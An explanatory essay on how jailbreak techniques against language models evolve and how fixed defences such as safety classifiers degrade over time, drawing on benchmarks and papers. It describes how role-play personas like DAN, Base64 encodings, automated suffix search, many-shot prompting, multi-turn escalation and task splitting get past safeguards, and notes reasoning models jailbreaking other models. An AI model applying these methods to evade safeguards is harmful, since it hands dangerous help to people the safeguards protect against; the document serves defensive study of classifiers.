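# How quickly jailbreak techniques change, and how fast fixed defences go stale

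## Jailbreaks, static defences and what it means for one to go stale

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a large language model that gets past its safeguards, so that it gives help it should refuse. Developers train these models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse requests for malware or for help with chemical weapons, and many also put separate filters around the model. Users have looked for ways past these measures from early on, and they share what they find. By early 2023, a website called JailbreakChat was collecting jailbreak prompts and letting visitors vote on which ones worked. Developers fix the weaknesses they learn of and users find others, so a defence built against one year's jailbreaks soon faces different ones.

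A single-purpose jailbreak works for only one request, often through a long story that leads up to it. A universal jailbreak is one technique that works for many different harmful requests. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, compares it to a recipe that a user can follow repeatedly to get accurate harmful information, and contrasts this with a one-off in which a model produces something toxic.

The stricter definition in common use comes from the AI developer Anthropic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) counts a technique as universal if it reliably gets past the safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a specific domain and draws out detailed, specific information. The definition was written with novices in mind. They cannot check whether an answer is right and need help at many points in a long technical process, so a single lucky answer helps them little.

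Testers use different thresholds for calling a jailbreak universal, however. The research nonprofit FAR.AI, in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), requires success on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Sharma and colleagues looked for a technique that answered all ten of their test questions with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model. A technique that answered eight out of ten would meet FAR.AI's threshold but not theirs, so "no universal jailbreak found" means different things in different reports.

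How a jailbreak is classified can matter a good deal. In June 2026 researchers at Amazon reported a way past the safeguards of Anthropic's new model Claude Fable 5, and the US government responded with export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw the model for all users. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, noted that the severity remained contested and that Anthropic described the finding as only "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks that treats universality as a matter of degree, so a technique scores higher the more distinct offensive tasks it works on.

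A universal jailbreak has two parts, which *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) calls the exploit and the payload. The exploit is a reusable wrapper, and the payload is the harmful request that the user puts inside it. Prompts on JailbreakChat typically ended in a blank for the user to fill in. The team took 76 distinct wrappers from that site and added a different request to each jailbreak in its dataset that lacked one, so that a classifier trained on the data could not rely on memorising requests. The team also reviewed 2,674 prompts that an earlier collection had labelled as jailbreaks and found that only 938 were universal. Many of the others were single-purpose role-plays. Wrappers circulate on forums and go in and out of fashion, while requests vary with the user, so a defender who wants to keep up has to track the wrappers.

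### Where the defence sits

Developers can put a defence inside the model or beside it. The defence inside the model is safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests. Retraining a leading model takes so much time and money that, according to Piet and colleagues, the safety training of deployed models often lags the latest jailbreaks by months or more. Repeated patching also makes the model too cautious, so that it declines legitimate requests, such as medical questions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) calls this over-refusal.

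A developer can run a classifier alongside the main model. The classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that screens requests, answers or both and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Sharma and colleagues started with a written list of permitted and forbidden content, used a language model to generate many artificial examples from it, and trained their classifiers on those examples. One classifier checks the incoming request. Another scores the answer as the main model produces it and cuts it off if the score gets too high. To cover a new kind of harm, the developer edits the list, generates new examples and retrains the classifier, without changing the main model.

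Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company spent several weeks rewriting the rules for its biology classifier, retraining it and checking the result. In testing with the new version, biology questions sent users to a less capable model about 85% less often. A linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads the main model's internal activity, is easier and quicker to retrain, though the Frontier Model Forum notes that each new version of the main model generally needs a new probe.

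All this assumes that the developer runs the model on its own machines. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run a copy without the classifier. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that nobody can then patch the weaknesses people find.

A static defence is a safeguard that its owner does not update after deployment. Safety training and classifiers can both be static, but either can also be updated. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026), for example, follows a small production classifier through six rounds of updates. The prompts sent to a static classifier change while the classifier stays the same. In the notation of Piet and colleagues, the distribution of prompts, p(x), and the distribution of labels, p(y), may shift over time, while p(y | x), the label for a given prompt, stays fixed. A prompt that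 was a jailbreak in March is still a jailbreak in November, but by then fewer people may be sending it and more may be sending prompts unlike those in the classifier's training data. Old training examples therefore remain correct but cover less and less of the incoming traffic.

### The threshold

A classifier produces a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold at which blocking starts. That choice affects two error rates. The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of jailbreaks that the classifier fails to flag. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but blocks more harmless requests, and raising it does the reverse.

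In practice the harmless traffic usually sets the threshold. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, write out the procedure. The developer chooses a false positive budget α, scores a set C of harmless prompts, and places the threshold at the (1 − α) quantile of those scores:

τ = Q₁₋α({s(x) : x ∈ C})

With 1,000 harmless prompts and a false-positive budget of 1%, the threshold is set so that ten of the prompts score above it. This calculation uses no jailbreaks, so it doesn't control the miss rate.

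Even a small false positive rate matters because harmless requests vastly outnumber jailbreaks. A service that receives one million harmless requests a day would wrongly block 1,000 of them at a false positive rate of 0.1% and 10,000 at 1%. The fixed classifier that Piet and colleagues tested caught 95.8% of jailbreaks at the lower rate and 98.0% at the higher, each give or take two points. If 1,000 jailbreaks also arrived that day, a number chosen only for illustration, the classifier would miss 42 at 0.1% and 20 at 1%. Catching those 22 extra jailbreaks would mean wrongly blocking 9,000 more harmless requests. Even at 0.1%, slightly more than half of the requests it flagged would be harmless.

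A miss rate therefore means little without the false positive rate. Developers of production systems aim to keep false positives low. Sharma and colleagues reported that their classifiers added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on real traffic, which would be 3,800 extra refusals per million requests. The follow-up by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), *CONSTITUTIONAL CLASSIFIERS++*, lowered the rate to 0.05%, or 500 per million.

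How many false positives a developer can tolerate depends on what happens to a flagged request. In one of their designs, Cunningham and colleagues let a first classifier that uses little compute flag roughly a tenth of all traffic, since a flag at that stage only sends the exchange to a better classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the company deliberately blocks so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic made this band much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The classifier it trained after the Amazon report blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also interrupts ordinary coding and debugging work more often.

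The false positive rate can also be wrong from the first day. Tehabsim and colleagues set detector thresholds for a 5% false positive rate on a curated set of instructions, then ran the detectors on prompts from real users. One detector's false positive rate rose to between about 12% and 27%, depending on the language model it was guarding. Resetting the thresholds on real traffic controlled false positives better, but showed that some detectors with good overall scores missed most of the prompts in particular jailbreak families. These were research detectors on small open models, so the exact percentages may not apply to commercial systems, but the problem probably does, because any threshold is fitted to the traffic used to set it.

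### Drift and adaptive attack

A static classifier can start to miss more jailbreaks for two reasons, drift and adaptive attacks. Drift is gradual change in the jailbreaks and ordinary requests the classifier receives, without anyone targeting it. For example, a user may drop an old prompt because the latest model refuses it, or pick up a new one because it is at the top of a forum that week, and the classifier may not recognise the new wording. An adaptive attack is one that somebody develops against a particular defence.

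Piet and colleagues measure only drift. They assume that attackers either do not know about the detector or do not try to evade it. This is a safe assumption for their data, because the prompts date from 2023, before the team built its classifier. It is weaker for a live service, where people notice when they are blocked and sometimes try again with different words. Figures for drift alone are therefore more likely to understate the growth in misses than to overstate it.

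In computer security, attackers normally target the specific defence they face, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that adversaries typically find new ways around defences that used to work. For example, *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) found that detectors relying on a fixed reading of the model's internal state are brittle against attackers who know how the detectors work.

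A defence that adapts to drift does not necessarily resist deliberate evasion, and vice versa. The best evidence comes from malware detection, where researchers have studied both problems for longer. *REPLICANT* (2026) compared defences over a three-year evaluation and found adaptation to drift and resistance to evasion "largely orthogonal". Retraining a hardened detector on newer samples in the usual way improved its ordinary accuracy but made it easier to evade. Attackers with inside knowledge of the detector succeeded 0.6% of the time before the retraining and 19.4% after it. Malware is not text, so the effect may differ in size for jailbreaks. But a defender who retrains a classifier every week on last week's traffic should not assume that this also stops people who deliberately try to evade it.

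### Four quantities that go by the name of half-life

When people ask about the half-life of a jailbreak or of a defence, they may have any of four things in mind.

| Quantity | Question it answers | Usual unit |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of the miss rate under drift | If nobody targets this classifier, how much more does it miss as time passes? | Percentage points per month, at a fixed false positive rate |
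| Effort to first break | How much work does a determined attacker need to find a jailbreak that succeeds? | Hours of work, or dollars |
| Working life of a technique | How long does a jailbreak go on working once somebody has it? | Months |
| Time to repair | How long after a report does the developer deploy a fix? | Days or weeks |

Only the working life of a technique is a half-life in the ordinary sense. The essay *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* models it like radioactive decay. If the half-life is h months, the chance that a technique still works after Δ months is 2^(−Δ/h), so with a half-life of six months, one technique in four would survive a year. A technique may stop working because the developer improves a classifier, because somebody else finds and reports it, or because it fails on the next model. The essay treats h as a free parameter and does not measure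 it. Its main point is that the jailbreaks defenders see may be weaker than the best ones that exist, because an attacker who expects much more capable models soon may prefer to keep a good jailbreak in reserve. If model capability doubles every 4.3 months, the figure the essay uses, then under the formula holding back is worthwhile once the half-life exceeds about three months.

The term "half-life" is misleading when applied to drift. The miss rate of the fixed classifier in Piet and colleagues rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. If the change was steady and exponential, misses doubled about every two months, which sounds alarming. But the share of jailbreaks caught fell from 99.8% to 94.5%, which gives a half-life of more than nine years under the same assumption. Both figures come from the same two endpoints, and neither is much use without the miss rates.

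Effort to first break measures the work needed to find a jailbreak, not the calendar time until someone finds one. AISI tested two systems released six months apart and needed 10 minutes of expert work to find a universal jailbreak for one and over 7 hours for the other. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimates the effort in dollars, at $58 for the weakest of four models and more than $14,000 for the two strongest, for which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak. An expert might put in the seven hours on launch day, or nobody might ever do so. So even if a classifier degrades very little from drift over a year, one expert may still be able to break it in an afternoon.

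Time to repair depends as much on the developer's organisation as on its technology. In the Fable 5 case, about three weeks passed between the model's release and its return with a new classifier, but that period also included the government's order and negotiations with the government. There is no common deadline for repairs. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave complains that laboratories decide for themselves when to update their safeguards after a report and do not guarantee that they will act on it. Time to repair is also measured from the report, so it excludes any time the jailbreak was in use before then.

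## The main families of jailbreak since 2022

A jailbreak family is a group of techniques that exploit the same weakness. How long a static classifier stays useful depends partly on whether people keep rewording attacks on the weaknesses its training data cover or find new weaknesses. About six families have become public since late 2022. The oldest, role-play, was still among the most effective in tests published in October 2026.

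### Two ways in which safety training fails

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, July 2023) proposed that safety training fails in two ways, which it called competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. Much of the later research draws on this paper to sort jailbreaks.

Competing objectives arise because developers train a chatbot to produce plausible text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These goals usually agree, but a prompt can make them conflict, so that refusing would mean disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or breaking off a text implausibly. The model may then answer. Wei and colleagues tested this explanation by rewriting their prompts so that the instructions no longer conflicted with refusing, and the prompts stopped working.

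Mismatched generalisation arises because a model's general training covers far more kinds of text than its safety training. The model may understand a harmful request written in a form its safety training didn't cover, such as a cipher, and answer it like any other request.

The team tested both ideas on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, the leading models of spring 2023. They used 32 harmful requests adapted from the developers' red-teaming and 317 new ones. Techniques built on these ideas succeeded on more than 96% of the requests, including all 32 from the red-teaming, even though the developers had used such examples to guide their safety training.

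This is still a hypothesis, though a prominent one according to *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025), which adds that researchers do not yet understand well why safeguards fail against particular jailbreaks. Wei and colleagues argued from it that larger models would still have competing objectives, because the conflict lies in the training goals, and that mismatched generalisation might get worse as models gain abilities that safety training doesn't cover. They concluded that a safeguard needs to be as sophisticated as the model it protects. A small classifier, for example, cannot judge a request written in a cipher that only the main model can read.

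| Family | Public from | Failure mode |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play and personas | Late 2022 | Competing objectives |
| Encodings and less-used languages | First half of 2023 | Mismatched generalisation |
| Automated search for prompts | July 2023 | Either, depending on what the search finds |
| Many-shot prompting | April 2024 | Both |
| Multi-turn escalation | April 2024 | Both |
| Splitting a task into innocent-looking parts | Words in 2023, whole projects in 2025 | Mostly mismatched generalisation |

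Wei and colleagues classified role-play and encodings. The other entries extend their scheme to techniques that mostly came later, and some of these classifications are debatable.

Two sets of tests from 2026 show how older techniques do against newer models. MLCommons, an association of companies and universities that develops benchmarks, ran publicly known techniques against eight open-weight models, which anyone can download. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reported the results in October. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) gave the technical details behind FAR.AI's ranking. The team collected 67 techniques, mostly from public sources, and in June and July ran combinations of them against commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI.

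### Role-play and personas

Users began sharing jailbreaks on social media soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Many of these prompts asked the model to play a character with no restrictions. The best known was DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". Wei and colleagues classed DAN as a case of competing objectives, because to refuse a request the model has to stop following its instructions about the character.

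Developers responded with more safety training, some of it on the jailbreaks in circulation. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 answered requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5. But that figure covers requests in general, and Wei and colleagues then jailbroke GPT-4, among other models.

Role-play still works as a jailbreak. In the MLCommons tests, role-play and template techniques drew unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, more than any other category. Simple persuasion, a closely related technique, also still works. *How basic persuasion can bypass AI safeguards* (Penn Today, July 2026) describes a study in which researchers used the kinds of persuasion that work on people to get past the safeguards of models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, from three leading developers.

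Role-play jailbreaks persist partly because they resemble ordinary use. People ask chatbots to write fiction, act out job interviews and speak like a teacher. A developer could block most of these jailbreaks by blocking role-play, but that would also block too many legitimate requests.

### Encodings and less-used languages

By the first half of 2023 users had also found that a model that refused a request in plain English might answer it when it was written in an unusual form. Wei and colleagues showed this with Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as letters and digits. Large models seem to learn Base64 from their general training data, but their safety training probably contains few or no requests written in it.

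Writing a harmful request in a less-used language can exploit a similar gap. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025), which introduced an earlier version of the MLCommons benchmark, reports that many safety mechanisms rely mainly on English data, so they can miss harmful requests in other languages.

Defenders can close this gap more directly than the one behind role-play. They can add encoded and translated examples to the training data, or decode a text before judging it. The automated judge in the 2026 MLCommons benchmark decodes answers before scoring them. Most services can also treat encoded requests with suspicion without affecting many legitimate users, because few people write to a chatbot in cipher. Translated requests are harder to handle this way, since a large share of legitimate users write in languages other than English.

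On recent open-weight models, encodings do little on their own. The MLCommons category that contains them drew unsafe answers between 12.0% and 14.9% of the time, compared with 11.1% for the same requests in plain form. Safety training may not explain these low rates, because a model that can't decode a request also gives a harmless answer, as Maple and colleagues point out. They add that the technique may begin to work once the model is capable enough, unless its safety training covers the encoded form. A low score for a weak model is therefore poor evidence that its successor will resist encodings.

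### Automated search and AI attackers

In July 2023 Zou and colleagues published a method for automatically finding strings of characters that make a model more likely to comply when a user adds them to a request. The search needs access to a model's internal workings, but strings found on open models also worked on some closed ones. By the end of the year other researchers had published methods that need only the target model's answers. In some of these, one language model attacks another by writing prompts and revising them after each reply.

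This kind of automated search exposes how narrow safety training is, because developers train on text that people write, while the program can try text that nobody would. Early strings often looked like gibberish, so defenders could easily respond by filtering out unnatural text. Later methods produced readable prompts that such filters didn't catch.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how much this family matters. Piet and colleagues left it out of their study of jailbreaks from 2023 because it was less common in practice, cost more and took expertise. Timm and colleagues left it out of their tests, also because of cost, but observed that it can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, where fixed prompts stop making progress. Both can be right, because someone who can break a weak model with a prompt from a forum has no reason to run a search, but a search becomes more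 worthwhile as safeguards improve.

AI has also made jailbreaking expertise easier to obtain. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver reported in August 2025 that large reasoning models could plan and carry out jailbreaks of other models with little human help. A classifier defending against such a model faces an adaptive attacker that may rewrite its prompt after each blocked attempt.

### Many-shot prompting

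At the start of 2023, a typical model could take in about 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at once, roughly the length of a long essay. A year later, some could take in a million or more. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking*, published on April 2, 2024, described a weakness created by these longer context windows.

A many-shot prompt contains a long series of made-up exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, followed by the real question. The model picks up the pattern and continues it. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it also lets a model learn a harmless new task from examples in the prompt.

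Anil, Durmus and colleagues, in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, measured how success grew with the number of examples. On Claude 2.0 the technique did not work at all with five examples and worked consistently with 256. The share of harmful answers was still rising in the longest prompts they tried on requests for malicious help, at nearly 70,000 tokens. The growth followed a power law:

−E[log P(harmful answer | n examples)] = C·n^(−α) + K

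The left side of the equation gets smaller as a harmful answer becomes more likely. C is the model's initial resistance, α is how fast the examples reduce it, and K is a lower limit that remains however many examples are added. Harmless tasks followed the same kind of curve, which suggests that the jailbreak uses the model's general ability to learn from examples. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had a higher α and so needed fewer examples.

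Anil and colleagues tried ordinary safety training and then training aimed at many-shot prompts. Both raised C in the formula but hardly changed α. If K is zero, multiplying C by r multiplies the number of examples an attacker needs by r^(1/α). If α were 0.5, for illustration, doubling C would force an attacker to use four times as many examples. This would have been a good defence if context windows had stayed short, but they had grown about 250-fold in a year. With the same α, C would have had to rise nearly sixteenfold to offset that growth.

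Changing the text that reaches the model worked much better, at least in one test. Long many-shot prompts that sought help with deception succeeded 61% of the time. Putting examples of refusals before the prompt lowered the rate only to 54%, but putting a warning about jailbreaks before and after the prompt lowered it to 2%. The team did not measure how the warning affects ordinary use, or test it against attackers who knew about it and tried to counter it.

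Changing the layout of the made-up exchanges altered C but not α. A filter that recognises one layout would therefore stop only that version. Adding a second jailbreak, based on competing objectives, raised the success rate at every length the team tested, so an attacker who combines techniques needs a shorter prompt.

Many-shot prompting fits both failure modes. The model's tendency to continue a pattern competes with its training to refuse, and safety training that works on short prompts fails to carry over to very long ones. Researchers had already described versions with a handful of examples in 2023, and Anthropic gave this as a reason to publish, since others would probably have found the longer version soon. The company briefed other developers first and had some mitigations in place when it announced the technique.

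There is less evidence on recent models. Timm and colleagues collected 67 techniques, including planting a few examples of earlier compliance, but they do not publish a success rate for that one. Neither their tests nor those of MLCommons give a separate result for the long form of this technique.

### Multi-turn escalation and split tasks

In April 2024, researchers at Microsoft described Crescendo, a technique in which the user begins with harmless questions and moves towards the harmful one over several messages, building on the model's own replies. No single message has to look alarming. Microsoft responded by changing its filters to check the whole conversation instead of only the latest message.

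Many benchmarks still test one message at a time, which can give a misleading picture of how well a model resists attacks in longer conversations. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) found that the success rates of single-turn and multi-turn attacks differed by as much as 55 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro, and by 35 points in the opposite direction for Nova Lite. Multi-turn escalation therefore still works on some recent models, and they can't be identified from good single-turn scores alone.

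Another family of jailbreaks splits up the task. By 2023, users were breaking a sensitive word into fragments that the model would put back together, and later attackers divided whole projects. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude in a spying campaign against about thirty organisations, partly by breaking the work into small technical tasks that seemed innocent by themselves. The company banned the accounts and extended its detection systems.

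Harmful content can also be scattered through an answer. Cunningham and colleagues found that a classifier that reads only the answer is vulnerable to this, so they replaced it with one that reads the request and answer together. This helps within one conversation, but if the parts arrive in separate conversations or from different accounts, only cross-request monitoring could connect them. The 2026 tests by MLCommons and FAR.AI do not cover such cases.

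### Whether new families replace old ones

If new families replaced old ones, then techniques from 2023 should hardly work on models from 2026, and a defender could drop the old examples from a classifier's training data. MLCommons has a measure that bears on this. It sends each model a set of harmful requests in plain form, then sends the same requests inside known jailbreaks. The resilience gap is the difference between the two shares of safe answers:

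resilience gap = safe answers to plain requests (%) − safe answers under attack (%)

In October 2025, Goel and colleagues reported that the average share of safe answers from 39 open-weight models fell from 79.9% to 60.1% under attack, a gap of 19.8 percentage points. All 39 models did worse under attack. In the 2026 version, unsafe answers rose from 11.1% to 18.7%, a gap of only 7.6 points.

It would be easy to read this as rapid progress, but Maple and colleagues warn against it. The two versions used different models, requests, techniques and judges. The mix of models alone makes a large difference. Three of the eight models in 2026 were small, with 31 billion parameters or fewer on the benchmark's definition, and their average gap was about 21 points, close to the result from the year before. That leaves an average of roughly zero for the five larger ones. (One of these, at about 31 billion,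 sits almost on the boundary.)

Model size may not explain the difference. One of the small models, Qwen 2.5 7B, came out in 2024, and MLCommons had used it to choose the most effective version of each technique, which probably inflated its gap. A gap near zero also does not prove that a model is robust. Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. They may have recognised the jailbreaks, failed to understand the altered requests, or given answers in a form that the automated judge could not read, but the results do not show which.

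The differences between categories are more informative:

| What the models received | Unsafe answers (2026, average of eight models) |
|---|---|
| Plain requests | 11.1% |
| Role-play and templates | 35.7% |
| Requests placed in a structured format | 32.8% |
| Encodings, direct commands to ignore the rules, and small changes to the text | 12.0% to 14.9% |

MLCommons does not publish these figures for each model, so the three small models could account for much of the 35.7%. They are very unlikely to account for all of it, because they would have had to give unsafe answers to about 95% of role-play prompts. Role-play therefore very probably still worked on some large models released in 2025 and 2026.

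The absolute levels are less certain. When MLCommons compared its automated judge with human reviewers, the judge wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe answers and missed 16.4% of unsafe ones. It cannot have wrongly flagged safe answers at that rate throughout the benchmark, because every result would then have been at least 37.9%, and some were lower. The sample used for the comparison must have been harder to judge than the benchmark as a whole, so the judge's error rate on the full benchmark is unknown. Judging errors could easily account for the few points that separate encodings from plain requests. They are less likely to explain a difference of almost 25 points for role-play, unless the judge is especially bad at assessing fiction.

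These results concern models without an outside classifier. FAR.AI tested commercial services, which can add one, and found very large differences between developers. Timm and colleagues tried 1,000 random combinations of their 67 techniques, of which 63 were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 in at least one domain and 18 were for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An experienced tester then put together 500 combinations by hand, of which 385 worked on Grok 4.5 and 231 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of the 1,500 combinations was a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

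So a good defence can remove most of the value of publicly known techniques, at least when people use them in a fixed form. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* adds that every weakness FAR.AI found belongs to a known class for which some developer already has a defence. But the old techniques do not disappear, because an attacker refused by one model can try the same prompt on another.

Protection can also weaken from one version to the next. Hand-built combinations produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but the newer model was no better in the other four domains, and in places worse. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that robustness improved markedly from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, but that most of this improvement was lost in Fable 5.1. A developer that stops testing old jailbreaks because the last model resisted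 them could miss such a reversal.

The evidence suggests that new jailbreak families add to the old ones rather than replace them. Encodings come closest to having been replaced, but they are still useful in combination with other techniques. Timm and colleagues' techniques include 17 ways of transforming text or turning it into other media, to be combined with a role-play or some other framing. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tested combinations of techniques that a model blocks individually, and presents the results as support for mismatched generalisation. A classifier that has learned to catch role-play and encodings separately may therefore need examples of the two together.

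### New families and new variants

Three of the six families became public in the eight months after ChatGPT's release, and the other three took more than two years. The count depends on how finely you divide them. Goel and colleagues sort text jailbreaks into three classes, while the 2026 MLCommons benchmark uses a scheme with 17 mechanisms. Several later families grew out of earlier techniques, as many-shot prompting did. But on any reasonable count, a new family appears at most a few times a year.

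Variants appear far faster. Piet and colleagues wrote that people were discovering new attacks almost daily. The 67 techniques in FAR.AI's collection can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways. If the success rate in the random sample held across all of them, more than six million would be universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and nearly two million for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures are rough because the sample was spread evenly over the main techniques and many combinations are near-duplicates, but no developer could work through millions of prompts one at a time.

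Timm and colleagues rewrote public prompts because they expected developers to have blocked the exact wording of any that had circulated widely, and the underlying mechanism to still work. They did not compare the original and rewritten prompts, but their assumption fits the other evidence. Developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it, as Gleave notes, yet role-play still works four years on. A fix that blocks one prompt, or even a hundred similar ones, leaves most of the family working.

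Most of the month-to-month change that a static classifier faces is thus likely to be new wording and new combinations within families its developer already knows. Training on new examples can deal with much of that, but a new family may need a different kind of classifier. Multi-turn escalation required filters that read the whole conversation, and scattered answers required one that reads the answer alongside the request. Many-shot prompts need a classifier with a long enough context window, which some safety models lack. Goel and colleagues had to replace the judges from an earlier MLCommons safety benchmark partly because some could not process the longer jailbreak prompts.

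## How a fixed classifier decays as jailbreaks change

If most new jailbreaks reword old ideas, how much a static classifier degrades depends on how quickly the wording in circulation changes. The best public records of these changes come from 2023, when users posted jailbreaks openly and researchers could collect them with their dates.

### How jailbreaks circulated in 2023

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023 from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets. They identified 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, mostly from users' tags.

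The team grouped the jailbreaks by similarity of wording and found 131 clusters, which it calls communities. About nine in ten contained fewer than nine prompts. A typical small cluster came from two accounts and circulated for 42 days. The larger clusters lasted 208 days on average, and about 24 accounts spread each one over seven sources. One of these, the original DAN prompt and its close variants, first appeared on January 8, 2023 and last appeared on October 11.

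These figures measure how long people kept posting a prompt, not how long it worked. They are also slightly too low for the larger clusters, some of which were still spreading when the collection ended. Even so, they suggest that if a classifier is trained on one month of jailbreaks, the few long-lived clusters in its training data will still be circulating six months later, but new clusters will have replaced most of the small ones.

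Most of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks belonged to amateurs, and 79% shared only once. But 28 accounts kept working on them for more than 100 days, and the most active one refined and shared 36 prompts over 250 days, adapting quickly to new models.

People also changed where they shared jailbreaks. Most came from Reddit and Discord until August 2023, but from September more than three quarters came from websites. Before that shift, a prompt typically reached the websites 23 days after it first appeared on Reddit or Discord. One cluster took more than three months to leave Discord, where the people posting it had asked others not to share it publicly in case developers noticed. A defender who gathered training examples only from the websites would have been at least three weeks behind on many prompts.

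Shen and colleagues also tested whether 55 prompts from the largest clusters still worked, using them to put 390 forbidden questions to three versions of GPT-3.5. The average success rate was 68.5% on the March 2023 version and 67.1% on the June version, but only 10.3% on the November version. The November version refused even simple arithmetic when the question came inside one of the blocked prompts, so the team suspected that OpenAI had added a safeguard against the prompts themselves.

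The prompts lost almost none of their effectiveness between March and June, and then most of them failed within five months, probably because of one change by the developer. A smooth half-life would therefore describe the decline badly. Even after that change, minor rewording raised the success rate of the best remaining prompt from 47.7% to as much as 85.7%, and three prompts from the smaller clusters still worked more than 80% of the time without any rewording.

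Jailbreaks grew longer during 2023, and their length peaked in the months when OpenAI updated ChatGPT, which suggests that users were reacting to new safeguards. But longer prompts aren't necessarily more sophisticated. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) found that the complexity of jailbreaks from real users stayed within limits over time and was not much higher than that of ordinary conversations. This is evidence against steady escalation, but an old classifier can still miss new jailbreaks that are no more complex than earlier ones, because they may use words that weren't in its training data.

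### A test set with dates

To measure how much this turnover hurts a classifier, researchers need jailbreaks and harmless requests from the same period, each with a date. Piet and colleagues built such a dataset, with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from late February to December 2023.

The harmless requests came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a public chatbot. About 900 of the jailbreaks came from the collection by Shen and colleagues, after Piet's team removed the prompts that were not universal. These jailbreaks are labelled with the dates people posted them.

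The other 3,000 jailbreaks are simulated from JailbreakChat, the website where visitors voted on prompts. Nobody outside the AI companies knows how often people used each prompt each day, so the team used votes as a stand-in. It recovered 188 archived copies of the site, calculated each prompt's net votes (upvotes minus downvotes), and assumed the count changed at a steady rate between copies.

It then imagined two kinds of user. Novices pick prompts that are already popular, so their chance of choosing a prompt is proportional to its net votes, v. Experienced users follow trends, so their chance is proportional to the rate at which votes are rising, dv/dt. Prompts with a negative value get no weight. For either kind of user, the probability of choosing prompt i from the m prompts on the site is

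P(i) = wᵢ / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₘ), where wᵢ = vᵢ for novices and dvᵢ/dt for experienced users

The team drew ten jailbreaks for each day, each equally likely to come from a novice or an experienced user. They drew only 74 different prompts in total, so each appears about 40 times on average, with a different harmful request inside each time. The drift in this part of the dataset is therefore partly a change in which of these prompts were popular.

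The team dated each prompt from the day its net votes peaked and ignored its earlier votes, which may make some prompts look newer than they were. A prompt could have been on the site for weeks before it entered the dataset, and a defender watching the site would have had it sooner.

A second feature of the dataset probably has the opposite effect. According to Shen and colleagues, JailbreakChat stopped updating after May 2023. If so, about three quarters of the dataset's jailbreaks come from a list that stopped growing in the first few months, while people kept inventing prompts elsewhere.

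### What happened to the frozen classifier

Piet and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters, to tell jailbreaks from harmless requests. They trained it on the first month of data and did not update it for the remaining nine. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

The paper also gives results at a false positive rate of 1%, which should not be mixed with these:

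| Miss rate of the frozen classifier | At 0.1% false positives | At 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the nine months | 0.2% | Not given |
| Average over the period | 4.2% | 2.0% |
| Last month | 5.5% | 2.5% |

Moving the threshold recovers only part of the lost performance, as the right-hand column shows. In the final month, allowing ten times as many false positives would have cut the miss rate from 5.5% to 2.5%. That is still more than twelve times the classifier's initial miss rate under the stricter false-positive limit.

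The paper does not calculate a half-life. The figure of more than nine years mentioned earlier assumes that the share of jailbreaks caught decays exponentially:

h = 9 × ln 2 / ln(99.8 / 94.5) ≈ 114 months, or about nine and a half years

The doubling time of about two months assumes instead that the miss rate grows exponentially:

T = 9 × ln 2 / ln(5.5 / 0.2) ≈ 1.9 months

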